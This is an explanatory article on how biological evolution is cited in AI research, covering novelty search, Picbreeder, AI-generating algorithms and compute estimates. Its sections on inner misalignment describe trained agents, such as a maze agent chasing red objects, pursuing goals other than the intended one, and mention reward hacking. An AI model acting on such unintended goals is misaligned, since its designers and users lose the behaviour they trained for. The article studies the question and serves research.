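# Biological evolution as evidence about AI: the argument for open-ended search and the argument for misalignment

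## Natural selection and the two arguments drawn from it

Biological evolution, the change in a population's inherited traits over generations, has produced every living species, including humans. AI researchers cite it as evidence in two separate debates. Researchers in open-endedness, the study of systems that keep inventing new things, argue that evolution shows how a search with no set goal can produce endless invention, and even human intelligence. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, argue that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, and they offer humans as the example. Both arguments rely on natural selection, the mechanism that Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace announced in 1858.

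### How natural selection works

Natural selection needs three things: individuals in a population differ in body and behaviour, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents, so the descendants of successful individuals tend to succeed too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes these conditions from a 1970 statement by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Darwin gave the example of wolves. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more cubs, which also have long legs, so long legs spread through the population over many generations. With enough rounds of selection, a light-sensitive patch can become an eye.

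Darwin compared natural selection to the work of breeders, who choose which dogs or pigeons will mate. In nature nobody chooses, but hunger, predators, disease and a shortage of nesting sites keep some animals from breeding while others survive and breed.

Biologists measure success in this contest by fitness, the expected number of offspring that a type leaves, relative to other types in the same population and environment. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives an example with moths in a polluted city, where dark wings are better camouflage. Suppose 1% of a light moth's offspring survive to breed, and each moth that breeds has 300 offspring. The fitness of the light type is 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene for dark wings raises survival to 1.33%, which gives a fitness of 4. The ratio of dark moths to light ones then grows by a third every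 generation. If the two types start in equal numbers, after seven generations the ratio is (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5 to 1, and dark moths make up almost 90% of the population. The same dark moths would become rarer if they were competing with a type that had a fitness of 5.

Counting an animal's own offspring leaves a puzzle. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself. Worker ants are sterile and spend their lives raising the queen's young. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains the solution that William Hamilton published in 1964. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal help its relatives may be helping copies of itself. Hamilton's rule states when such a gene will spread:

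rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring. Their relatedness, r, is the chance that both carry copies of the same ancestral gene at a given place in the genome. It is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. Suppose a bird gives up one expected chick of its own to help a full sibling raise three more. Then rb = ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than the cost of 1, so the gene for helping spreads. If the recipient is a first cousin, rb is only ⅜, and the gene does not spread. The proof of the rule depends on nontrivial assumptions, but the basic idea is widely accepted.

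Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's own fitness plus its effects on the fitness of others, with each effect weighted by r, their genetic relatedness to the organism. Alignment writers usually mean this quantity when they talk about what evolution selected for.

Animals don't have to calculate what will increase their fitness. A bird that feeds whatever chicks are in its nest will nearly always feed its own, so the habit usually increases its fitness. Cuckoos exploit this habit by laying eggs in other birds' nests, and feeding a cuckoo chick doesn't increase the host's fitness. A proxy drive is a motive, such as hunger or lust, that spread because it was correlated with fitness in the past.

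### Search, objectives and training

In computer science, a search goes through a set of possibilities, such as chess moves or robot designs, keeping some and discarding others. An objective function is a rule, set by a designer, for scoring the possibilities, and the search is meant to find ones that score higher. Much of machine learning searches the possible settings of a neural network in this way.

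A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input into an output. The standard way to train one is gradient descent, which nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers a measured error. A toy network might have a single weight, w, and multiply its input by w. If it should return 6 when given 2, the error can be measured as the squared difference between its output and 6, or (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the error is 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so raising w will lower the error. Raising w by 0.05 times the size of the slope brings it to 1.8 and cuts the error to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3, where the error is zero.

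Large AI models have billions of weights, and the same kind of adjustment runs billions of times. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), an outline of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares this to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about its DNA. Engineers choose the measure of error, but they do not write a goal into the weights. If the finished model pursues a goal, that goal was associated with low error during training.

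Some searches have no objective function of this sort. An objective-free search rewards something other than progress towards a chosen end, for instance novelty or bare survival. People who build such searches hope for open-endedness, and for a long time they had only loose definitions of it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offered a formal one. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, which they call artifacts, and who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended, for that observer, if it meets two conditions:

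- Novelty: for any fixed t and any later artifact T, a still later artifact T′ exists that is harder to predict, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E is the average over chance.
- Learnability: seeing more of the series always helps, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the viewer soon learns everything there is to learn about static. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails on learnability, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned an ever wider range of tasks in a simulated world, and estimate that its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They count biological evolution as open-ended.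 It has been producing new forms for some four billion years, though this doesn't prove that it will always do so.

In AI alignment, inner misalignment means that a trained or evolved agent pursues a goal other than the one it was trained or selected on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same score, and their scores do not show which goal each has. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained agent may head for either. The paper applies the term inner alignment more strictly, to models that run their own search against a goal they represent internally. It calls such a model a mesa-optimizer and the training process that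 produced it the base optimizer.

Inner misalignment differs from reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a faulty measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In the maze, the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted and could still end up with an agent that chases red things.

### The argument for open-ended search

In premise form, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection sought no end product. Nothing in the process specified eyes, wings or brains in advance.
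2. Natural selection produced unbounded invention, and human intelligence along with it.
3. Therefore a search without a set goal can produce unbounded invention and human intelligence.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) makes a closely related argument. Clune proposes that researchers stop assembling intelligence piece by piece and instead build an algorithm that generates it from simple beginnings. Clune calls this the only approach "that we are certain can work", because it has already worked on Earth. The emphasis differs slightly from the premises above, since Clune stresses how simple and unintelligent the Darwinian algorithm is, while other writers in the field stress that it had no goal. Clune also concedes that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and treats it as an open question how to capture the causes of evolution's success in an algorithm that computers could run in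 the coming years. The conclusion in line 3 does not address that question.

The main proponents of the argument for open-ended search are Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman, Lisa Soros and Clune, and more recently Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

### The argument for misalignment

The other argument uses the same history:

1. Natural selection selected the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness alone.
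2. Humans pursue other things. They care about food, art and friendship for their own sake, and many use contraception.
3. Therefore training on a goal need not produce a mind with that goal.

Hubinger and colleagues call evolution the base optimizer and the human brain a mesa-optimizer. A plant only carries out responses that selection has shaped, whereas a human makes plans, sometimes for things that selection never favoured. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of deciding not to have children.

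Writers differ on how strong line 3 should be. "Need not" is the cautious version. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an essay on the dispute, reports a bolder one: humans are "the one case we have of a process creating general intelligence", the goals diverged in that case, and so alignment does not happen by default. Soares separates the versions in *humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Soares thinks it should be uncontroversial that humans trade fitness off against other values, but expects more disagreement with the further claim that an AI which cared about goodness only as much as humans care about fitness would make a bad future.

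The main authors on this side are Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Hubinger and colleagues.

### No objective, or exactly one

The two arguments seem to start from contradictory premises, since open-endedness researchers say that evolution had no objective and alignment writers say that it had exactly one.

Much of the conflict comes from using one word for both a target product and a criterion for what stays and what goes. Open-endedness researchers deny that evolution had a target product, while alignment writers assert that it had a criterion. A process can have the criterion without the target. For example, a landlord who keeps any shop that pays its rent applies a strict rule without planning what the shops will sell. It helps to call the criterion an explicit incentive, meaning the pressure that a search process actually applies,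 as distinct from what its designer hopes to get. On this reading, evolution had an explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, but no designer. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes evolution in roughly this way.

The two arguments still partly conflict on this reading, because each needs an answer about fitness that somewhat weakens the other. If fitness is an objective in the full sense, evolution was an ordinary optimizer with a very simple score, which makes it a weaker example of what search can do without an objective. If fitness is only a running tally of whatever happened to reproduce, humans had no goal to depart from, and the misalignment argument loses its first premise. Whether fitness is an objective is still disputed.

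### Existence proofs and forecasts

Both arguments, as stated above, conclude only that something can happen, so one example is enough to prove either conclusion, however much the Earth differs from a computer. A single process that produced intelligence without aiming at it refutes the claim that intelligence can arise only from a process that aims at it. Humans are enough to refute the claim that selecting for a trait always yields minds that want that trait, provided the premises are true.

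A forecast about AI requires more, and it is usually argued by analogy. In the general form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), one thing resembles another in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the second plausibly has that feature too. The conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" that they too were inhabited. The Earth proves that a planet can bear life, but it is evidence about Mars only to the extent that the two planets share the conditions that make life possible, and these may not include having a moon.

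Darwin also reasoned by analogy, from domestic breeding to natural selection. In an 1860 letter, he claimed only that the comparison made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", enough to justify testing it against the facts.

The misalignment argument depends on whether AI training shares whatever caused human goals to diverge from fitness. If the cause was the one in the maze, where many different goals would have earned the same score in the past, it could operate in any system that people train on a score, including neural networks. But the cause may have been specific to biology. The blogger peralice argues in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) that a genome builds a body and cannot specify an abstract goal for the adult brain, whereas training adjusts the artificial "brain" directly. If that is why humans do not pursue fitness, their case is little evidence about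 AI. Clune's programme similarly requires a computer search to share whatever made evolution keep producing new forms of life.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call their comparison with evolution an evocative analogy "and, to some extent, an existence proof". They add that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny, and they rest their case on other arguments. peralice accepts the existence proof but rejects using evolution to forecast what AI will do, partly because better evidence is now available. Most wars kill or wound fewer than a million people, which is a fair starting point for guessing the toll of the next war but a poor way to estimate the toll of a war already under way, when people can look at reports from the front. In the same way, on this view, evolution may have been a reasonable part of anyone's best guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train models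 and watch what they do in unfamiliar situations. This is a strong objection to using evolution to estimate how likely AI is to behave in a given way, though not to the weaker claim that a mind can end up with goals its makers did not select for, which peralice grants.

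## Maze robots rewarded for novelty instead of progress

Besides citing the history of life, open-endedness researchers have run searches without a set goal on computers, where they can count how often a search succeeds. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, evolved simulated robots in a maze and rewarded them only for ending up somewhere new, a method called novelty search. These robots reached the goal of a maze that robots rewarded for approaching the goal almost never solved. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, added a walking robot and several checks on the maze result. These results are the best-known experimental support for the claim that ignoring a goal can be the better way to reach it.

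### Deceptive objectives and stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley use a Chinese finger trap to illustrate a deceptive objective, meaning an objective function that leads search into dead ends. The trap is a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer has to push both fingers further in. A search that scored every move by how far apart the fingers were would reject this move. Pushing inward is a stepping stone because it makes escape possible, even though it looks like a move in the wrong direction.

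Learning to walk poses the same problem. Early in the search, all the robots fall over. A search that rewards distance will favour a robot that lunges forward and falls far from its starting point over one that swings its legs and falls on the spot, even though walking depends on swinging the legs. Programmers can set a series of easier tasks instead, for instance by first hanging the robot from a string, but then they have to know the intermediate steps in advance. Lehman and Stanley expect these steps to be generally harder to identify for more ambitious goals.

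They deliberately define deception loosely, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm does not solve it in a reasonable time. The definition therefore gives no way to tell whether a particular goal, such as human-level intelligence, is deceptive before people have pursued it and failed.

### How novelty search works

The robot in the maze has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that act as a compass pointing to the goal. A small neural network turns these readings into steering and forward motion. The robot can therefore use the direction of the goal to navigate, and only the rule for choosing parents ignores the goal. The networks evolve through an algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very simple networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection to a copy of a parent.

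In the ordinary version of the experiment, a robot's score was 300 minus its distance from the goal when its time ran out. Novelty search replaces that score and leaves everything else in NEAT unchanged. It works as follows:

1. Describe the behaviour. The program lets the robot drive for 400 time steps and records only the point where it stops. Two robots that stop at the same point count as identical, whatever routes they took.
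2. Measure sparseness. The program finds the k nearest end points among the current population and an archive of earlier robots, and averages their distances: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]. Here x is the new robot's end point and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
3. Update the archive. If ρ is above a threshold, the end point goes into the archive permanently. The threshold starts at 3, falls by 5% if 2,500 robots in a row fail to qualify, and rises by 20% if more than four qualify in that span.
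4. Select. Robots with high sparseness become parents, and their mutated offspring replace other members of a population of 250.

Suppose k is 3. Robot A stops in a crowded dead end 20 units from the goal, and its three nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away, so its sparseness is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. Robot B stops in an empty corridor 120 units from the goal, and its nearest neighbours are 30, 40 and 50 units away, so its sparseness is 40. The ordinary score is 280 for A and 180 for B, so a search for progress would breed from A, whereas novelty search breeds from B and adds B's end point to the archive. If three of B's offspring then stop 1, 2 and 3 units from that point, the sparseness there falls to 2, and the search no longer favours that corridor over the dead end.

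This example uses plain distance, as the 2008 paper does. The 2011 paper gives squared distance as the measure. In both papers, the program separately checks whether any robot has stopped within five units of the goal, and ends the run if one has.

### Results in the mazes and on two legs

Lehman and Stanley built a medium maze, with dead ends that come close to the goal, and a hard maze, where a robot has to move well away from the goal before reaching it. They compared novelty search with selection by the ordinary score and with random selection of parents. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots. The 2011 paper added a version of the hard maze without two of its outer walls.

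| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by rewarding progress | Solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not run |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average to find a solution, while the search that rewarded progress needed 56,334. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, which needed 35,109 robots on average. Rewarding progress in that maze worked no better than choosing parents at random, because robots kept ending up in the dead ends nearest the goal.

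The walking robot was a harder test. It had two legs with six movable axes in total, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was on the ground. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres in 15 simulated seconds, against 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best single walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search covered 6.8. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. The two searches did not use quite the same information, since novelty search compared robots by their position at every second and the distance score used only their total distance. Lehman and Stanley answer that adding the extra information to the distance score would have favoured one style of walking over another.

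Novelty search also found smaller networks. Its solutions to the medium maze averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67 for the search that rewarded progress, and its walkers had 88 compared with 273.

These results show that rewarding progress is not always the best way to make progress. NEAT already had a standard safeguard against dead ends, which protects unusual networks from competition, but this was not enough in the hard maze.

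### Did selection make life complex?

Lehman and Stanley took their idea partly from a dispute in biology over why the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. The obvious explanation is that natural selection favoured complexity. In 1996 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed another. Life began close to the minimum complexity that a cell needs to reproduce, and no lineage can fall below that minimum. If lineages gain and lose complexity at random, the most complex one will therefore still tend to become more complex over time. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter, who ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other side.

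Biologists call this a passive trend. In a driven trend, lineages gain complexity more often than they lose it. The biologist Daniel McShea worked out ways to tell the two apart. If the trend is driven, the simplest organisms should become more complex along with the rest. Bacteria are still simple and abundant, which suggests that the trend for life as a whole is passive.

Michael Lynch, another biologist, reached a similar conclusion from genetics. In a small population, luck can outweigh small differences in fitness, so slightly harmful additions to the genome can spread. Animals and plants have much smaller populations than bacteria. Lynch argues that much of the complexity of their genomes built up this way and that selection would have removed it from a larger population. If so, strong selection can hinder invention by discarding variants that do worse than their parents but might have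 led to something better.

Other biologists dispute this picture. Richard Dawkins, reviewing Gould's book in 1997, objected that Gould had measured the wrong thing. The eye improved through a long series of changes that selection preserved because each helped its owner to see, and arms races between predators and prey drive such improvements. A passive trend explains the rising upper limit of complexity, but random drift would not assemble a working eye. There is also evidence of driven trends within particular groups. Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills reported in 2008 that the limbs of crustaceans had become more specialised in most of the separate lineages they compared.

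Lehman and Stanley themselves call the passive view controversial. They define open-endedness as the continual production of new forms, and acknowledge that many researchers also require the new forms to be useful to their owners.

### From the maze to natural evolution

Natural selection rewards a new behaviour only if it helps the animal survive or breed. Lehman and Stanley accept this but argue that nature encourages novelty indirectly. A species that finds a new way of living escapes its competitors. Rare types sometimes do better because they are rare, as when female guppies prefer unfamiliar males. Any new form can also persist as long as it survives and reproduces. They suggest viewing evolution as a passive kind of novelty search, in which survival and reproduction are the minimum requirement.

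The species that escapes its competitors and the guppy that attracts more mates both spread because they leave more offspring, so both are examples of selection. The suggestion that new forms persist because little opposes them is closer to Gould's passive trend. The maze experiment's runs with random selection resemble this, and only 4 of 40 solved the hard maze. Removing the pressure to approach the goal was therefore not enough. The search succeeded when the experimenters added a different pressure, towards unvisited places. Drift might achieve more over the billions of years evolution has had than in a run of 250,000 robots, but the maze results do not show that it would.

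Lehman and Stanley also decided which differences between robots counted as new. They compared the robots' end points, which suits a task of reaching a place, and they tested how much this choice mattered. Recording 200 points along each route instead of one made no significant difference. Neither did dividing the maze into squares and treating all robots in a square as the same, unless the squares were very large. With only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long but still worked. When they described each robot just by its distance from the goal, robots in quite different parts of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The method can therefore work with a crude description of behaviour, provided that the description still distinguishes the stepping stones from one another.

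Novelty search also depended on the maze's walls. In the closed maze, once robots had run out of easily reached places to stop, they could find new ones only by getting better at steering round obstacles. Without two of the outer walls, robots could earn novelty by wandering off into empty space in slightly different directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. That was not significantly better than the 2 in 100 for rewarding progress, so the open maze gives no reason to prefer the ordinary method either. But it does show that dropping the goal helps only when something else confines the search to useful behaviour. In nature, physics and the need to survive rule out most possible bodies, but the experiment cannot show whether they channel evolution towards invention as effectively as the walls did the robots.

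Lehman and Stanley caution that novelty search is not simply better. It does not tend to refine a solution once it finds one, and they do not expect it to suit tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing limits the possible answers. They suggest using an ordinary objective to refine what novelty search discovers, or rewarding novelty and progress together. When the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with progress found more exact ones. Lehman and Stanley also concede that endless novelty can be dull, since a robot could go on forever finding new stopping points that barely differ from earlier ones.

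### Picbreeder

The other main evidence for search without a goal is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. NEAT then mutated the small neural networks that generated them, and the site displayed the offspring. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed further. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) dates the site from 2008 to about 2016 and uses a dataset of 9,758 published images with their ancestry.

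Most networks of this kind produce meaningless blobs, yet visitors found butterflies, skulls, apples and cars, often without looking for them. In one lineage that Earle and colleagues trace, a face led to an eye, the eye to a frog, and the frog to a car. They also report that evolution fails to reproduce one of these images when a program sets it as the target and breeds the images closest to it.

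In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extended this lesson to science, technology and education. For example, the people who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build a computer, but early computers needed vacuum tubes. Stanley and Lehman advise collecting interesting stepping stones and distrusting ambitious targets. Examples like the vacuum tube trace the history of a success backwards, so they do not show how many people followed their curiosity and found nothing useful.

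Picbreeder had no overall objective, but thousands of people judged its pictures. They recognised half-formed faces and liked symmetry, whereas natural selection involves no such judgement. To see how much the judges mattered, Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced the people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that can interpret images. Each run produced 2,000 published pictures. Without assigned personalities, the model kept publishing variations on a few shapes, and its archives were barely more varied than those of a control that chose at random. Assigning it 1,000 different personalities brought it close to the human archive on measures of variety, and slightly ahead on one, but 10 to 20% of the pictures were then uninterpretable noise. The same breeding system produces very different archives depending on who chooses the pictures, so Picbreeder's success is partly evidence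 about human judgement.

### The same skull from two different networks

Gradient descent can directly reproduce a Picbreeder image such as the skull, which means the skull was not a deceptive objective for every method. So the case for open-ended search needed some other advantage. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) looked for one inside the networks that generate the images.

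A Picbreeder network takes the position of a point and returns a colour, so running it over every point draws the picture. Drawing the output of a single neuron in the same way shows what that neuron contributes. Kumar and colleagues took the network that drew a skull, converted it into standard layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to match the original picture at every point. The two skulls look the same. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the earlier layers show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the final layer.

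They then varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network altered the skull in orderly ways, such as opening its mouth or making it wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the skull with no visible logic. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect one another. The researchers expect such a network to be worse at learning new things and generating variations, even when its current output is perfect.

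Kumar and colleagues propose that the order of discovery explains the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before any image looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favored finding symmetry first. But Picbreeder also differed from ordinary training in its human judges, its sparse wiring and the gradual growth of its networks, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not separate these possible causes. They point to a 2011 experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards fixed Picbreeder images without people choosing. Those networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target was at least part of the problem.

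Later experiments have weakened the case that open-ended search is necessary. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised the weights on its connections and retrained it by gradient descent. The new network recovered part of the original's organisation, including many symmetrical features, but never fully matched it. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made it more orderly. Other ways of pruning to the same size did not have this effect, and the number of layers also mattered. Some of the difference that Kumar and colleagues found may therefore come from the shape of the network rather than the search method.

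*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman and Stanley co-authored, concludes that suitable training may produce well-organised networks without an open-ended search. The researchers trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly while a second network compressed the activity of their neurons into a few numbers. The training penalised activity that the second network could not compress, which favours regular patterns. Gradient descent then found noticeably more symmetrical representations, although not in every run, and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less well. The same penalty helped a small language-model-style network learn division modulo 97. The fastest version mastered problems it had not seen in training after a median of 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 for ordinary training.

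It is less clear whether large language models have this problem. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They allow that GPT-4 may have learned a single method of addition, but it may instead have learned enough separate methods to cover every case. Either would produce correct answers, so testing the hypothesis requires looking inside the model. The interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that the insides of neural networks are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Sheppard and colleagues reply that describing a network's representations is a different task from judging whether they are good.

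## Life on Earth as proof of concept, and attempts to repeat it in software

Novelty search and Picbreeder were small experiments, and in both, people decided what counted as new or interesting. Evolution on Earth produced human intelligence without anyone deciding this. Clune relies on this when proposing that programmers write an algorithm to generate general AI. Whether they can do so in practice depends partly on how much computation evolution used and how much luck was involved.

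### AI-generating algorithms

Clune calls the usual approach of building an intelligent machine piece by piece the "manual" path. It requires somebody to eventually join the pieces together. Clune lists dozens of them and doubts that people could combine them all, since the most ambitious attempts so far had joined about six to thirteen. An AI-generating algorithm would find the pieces itself. Clune also cites the history of computer vision, in which programmers used to design detectors for edges and textures by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own detectors did better.

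The programme has three parts, which Clune calls pillars:

- Learning the architecture. A program searches for good ways to wire a neural network.
- Learning how to learn. An outer process trains an agent on many different tasks, so that the agent gets better at picking up a new one. Clune compares the outer process to evolution, and the agent's own learning to what an animal learns during its life.
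- Generating environments. A program invents the tasks and worlds in which agents learn, and presents them in a useful order.

Clune considers generating environments the hardest of the three and the least studied. He argues that defining intelligence and rewarding environments that produce more of it would fail. In an example he borrows from Stanley and Lehman, someone who tries to breed intelligent life from bacteria by giving them IQ tests learns nothing, because every bacterium scores zero.

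Evolution avoided this problem because organisms kept creating new niches, or ways of making a living, for other organisms. Gazelles gave cheetahs prey, cheetahs gave microbes a new place to live, and trees created niches for vines and canopy butterflies. Within a niche, competition still rewards performance, so faster cheetahs replace slower ones. Clune thinks novelty search lacks this combination of new niches and competition within them, since it rewards difference but not quality.

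Clune, Lehman, Stanley and Rui Wang tried to reproduce the process in a program called POET, which pairs simulated walking robots with obstacle courses. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, perhaps by widening a gap. The program keeps the new course only if that course is neither too hard for every robot nor too easy. The best available robot then starts training on it. The program can also replace a robot that has stopped improving with one that learned a useful skill on another course. POET solved courses that direct training could not. But Hughes and colleagues expect it to run out of novelty once its robots can cross every terrain the program can describe.

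### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would take to rerun the evolution of intelligence on a computer. They left out the billions of years that life spent on basic chemistry, because engineers already have electricity and do not need to reinvent the cell. They counted only the activity of nervous systems, as follows:

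1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵.
2. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To fit a billion years into a one-year run, the computer must work 10⁹ times faster than life did.
3. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. A realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million, and the most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could cost up to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

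Their published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year, though the inputs above give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Computing power was then growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would only have reached the bottom of the published range.

Ajeya Cotra reached a comparable figure in a 2020 report on forecasting AI. She assumed 10²¹ animals, mostly tiny worms, each performing the equivalent of 10⁴ operations per second for a billion years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. That gives a total of 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's range is about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the whole year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times larger.

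A programmer simulating evolution could avoid much of its waste. Much of natural selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Selection also favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, such as a longer childhood and a brain that needs more energy. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which evolution did not have to simulate.

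Some of these savings conflict with the argument for open-ended search. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could select directly for intelligence, using a series of gradually harder tests. Clune and Stanley doubt that anyone can write such a series, because the stepping stones to intelligence may not look intelligent. If they are right, a programmer cannot skip all of evolution's detours, because some of them led to the human mind.

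### Whether evolution would produce intelligence again

These estimates assume that repeating evolution on one Earth would be enough to produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom describe one possibility in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, and another in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here does not obviously favour either one. This is called an observation selection effect.

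Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. According to the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Someone who initially found easy and hard intelligence equally likely should then consider easy intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely. This would rescue the evolutionary argument, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

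The self-sampling assumption is that each person should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. Used alone, it makes the fact that humans evolved uninformative, because all observers come from planets where intelligence evolved. But it still allows conclusions from traits that observers did not need in order to exist. Suppose someone starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely, that echolocation evolves on 1% of inhabited planets and that it evolves on all of them. Because bats and dolphins use echolocation, the second hypothesis becomes 100 times as likely as the first.

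The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became clever independently of apes. So evolving tool use from a simple nervous system probably did not require extraordinary luck.

This evidence has gaps, however. Octopuses, crows and humans all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. The steps from a crow's abilities to a human's may also be hard, since only one lineage has taken them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many particular ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, but that on the self-sampling assumption it might still be exceedingly hard. Clune's proof therefore shows only that evolution can produce general intelligence,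 and a computer that copied evolution faithfully might fail on almost every run.

Stephen Jay Gould raised a similar worry about evolution in general in *Wonderful Life* (1989), arguing that if someone could rewind the tape of life and play it again, a small early difference would lead to a very different outcome. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one mechanism that would have this effect. If a mutation helps only organisms that already carry certain other mutations, the chance order in which mutations occur determines what can evolve later.

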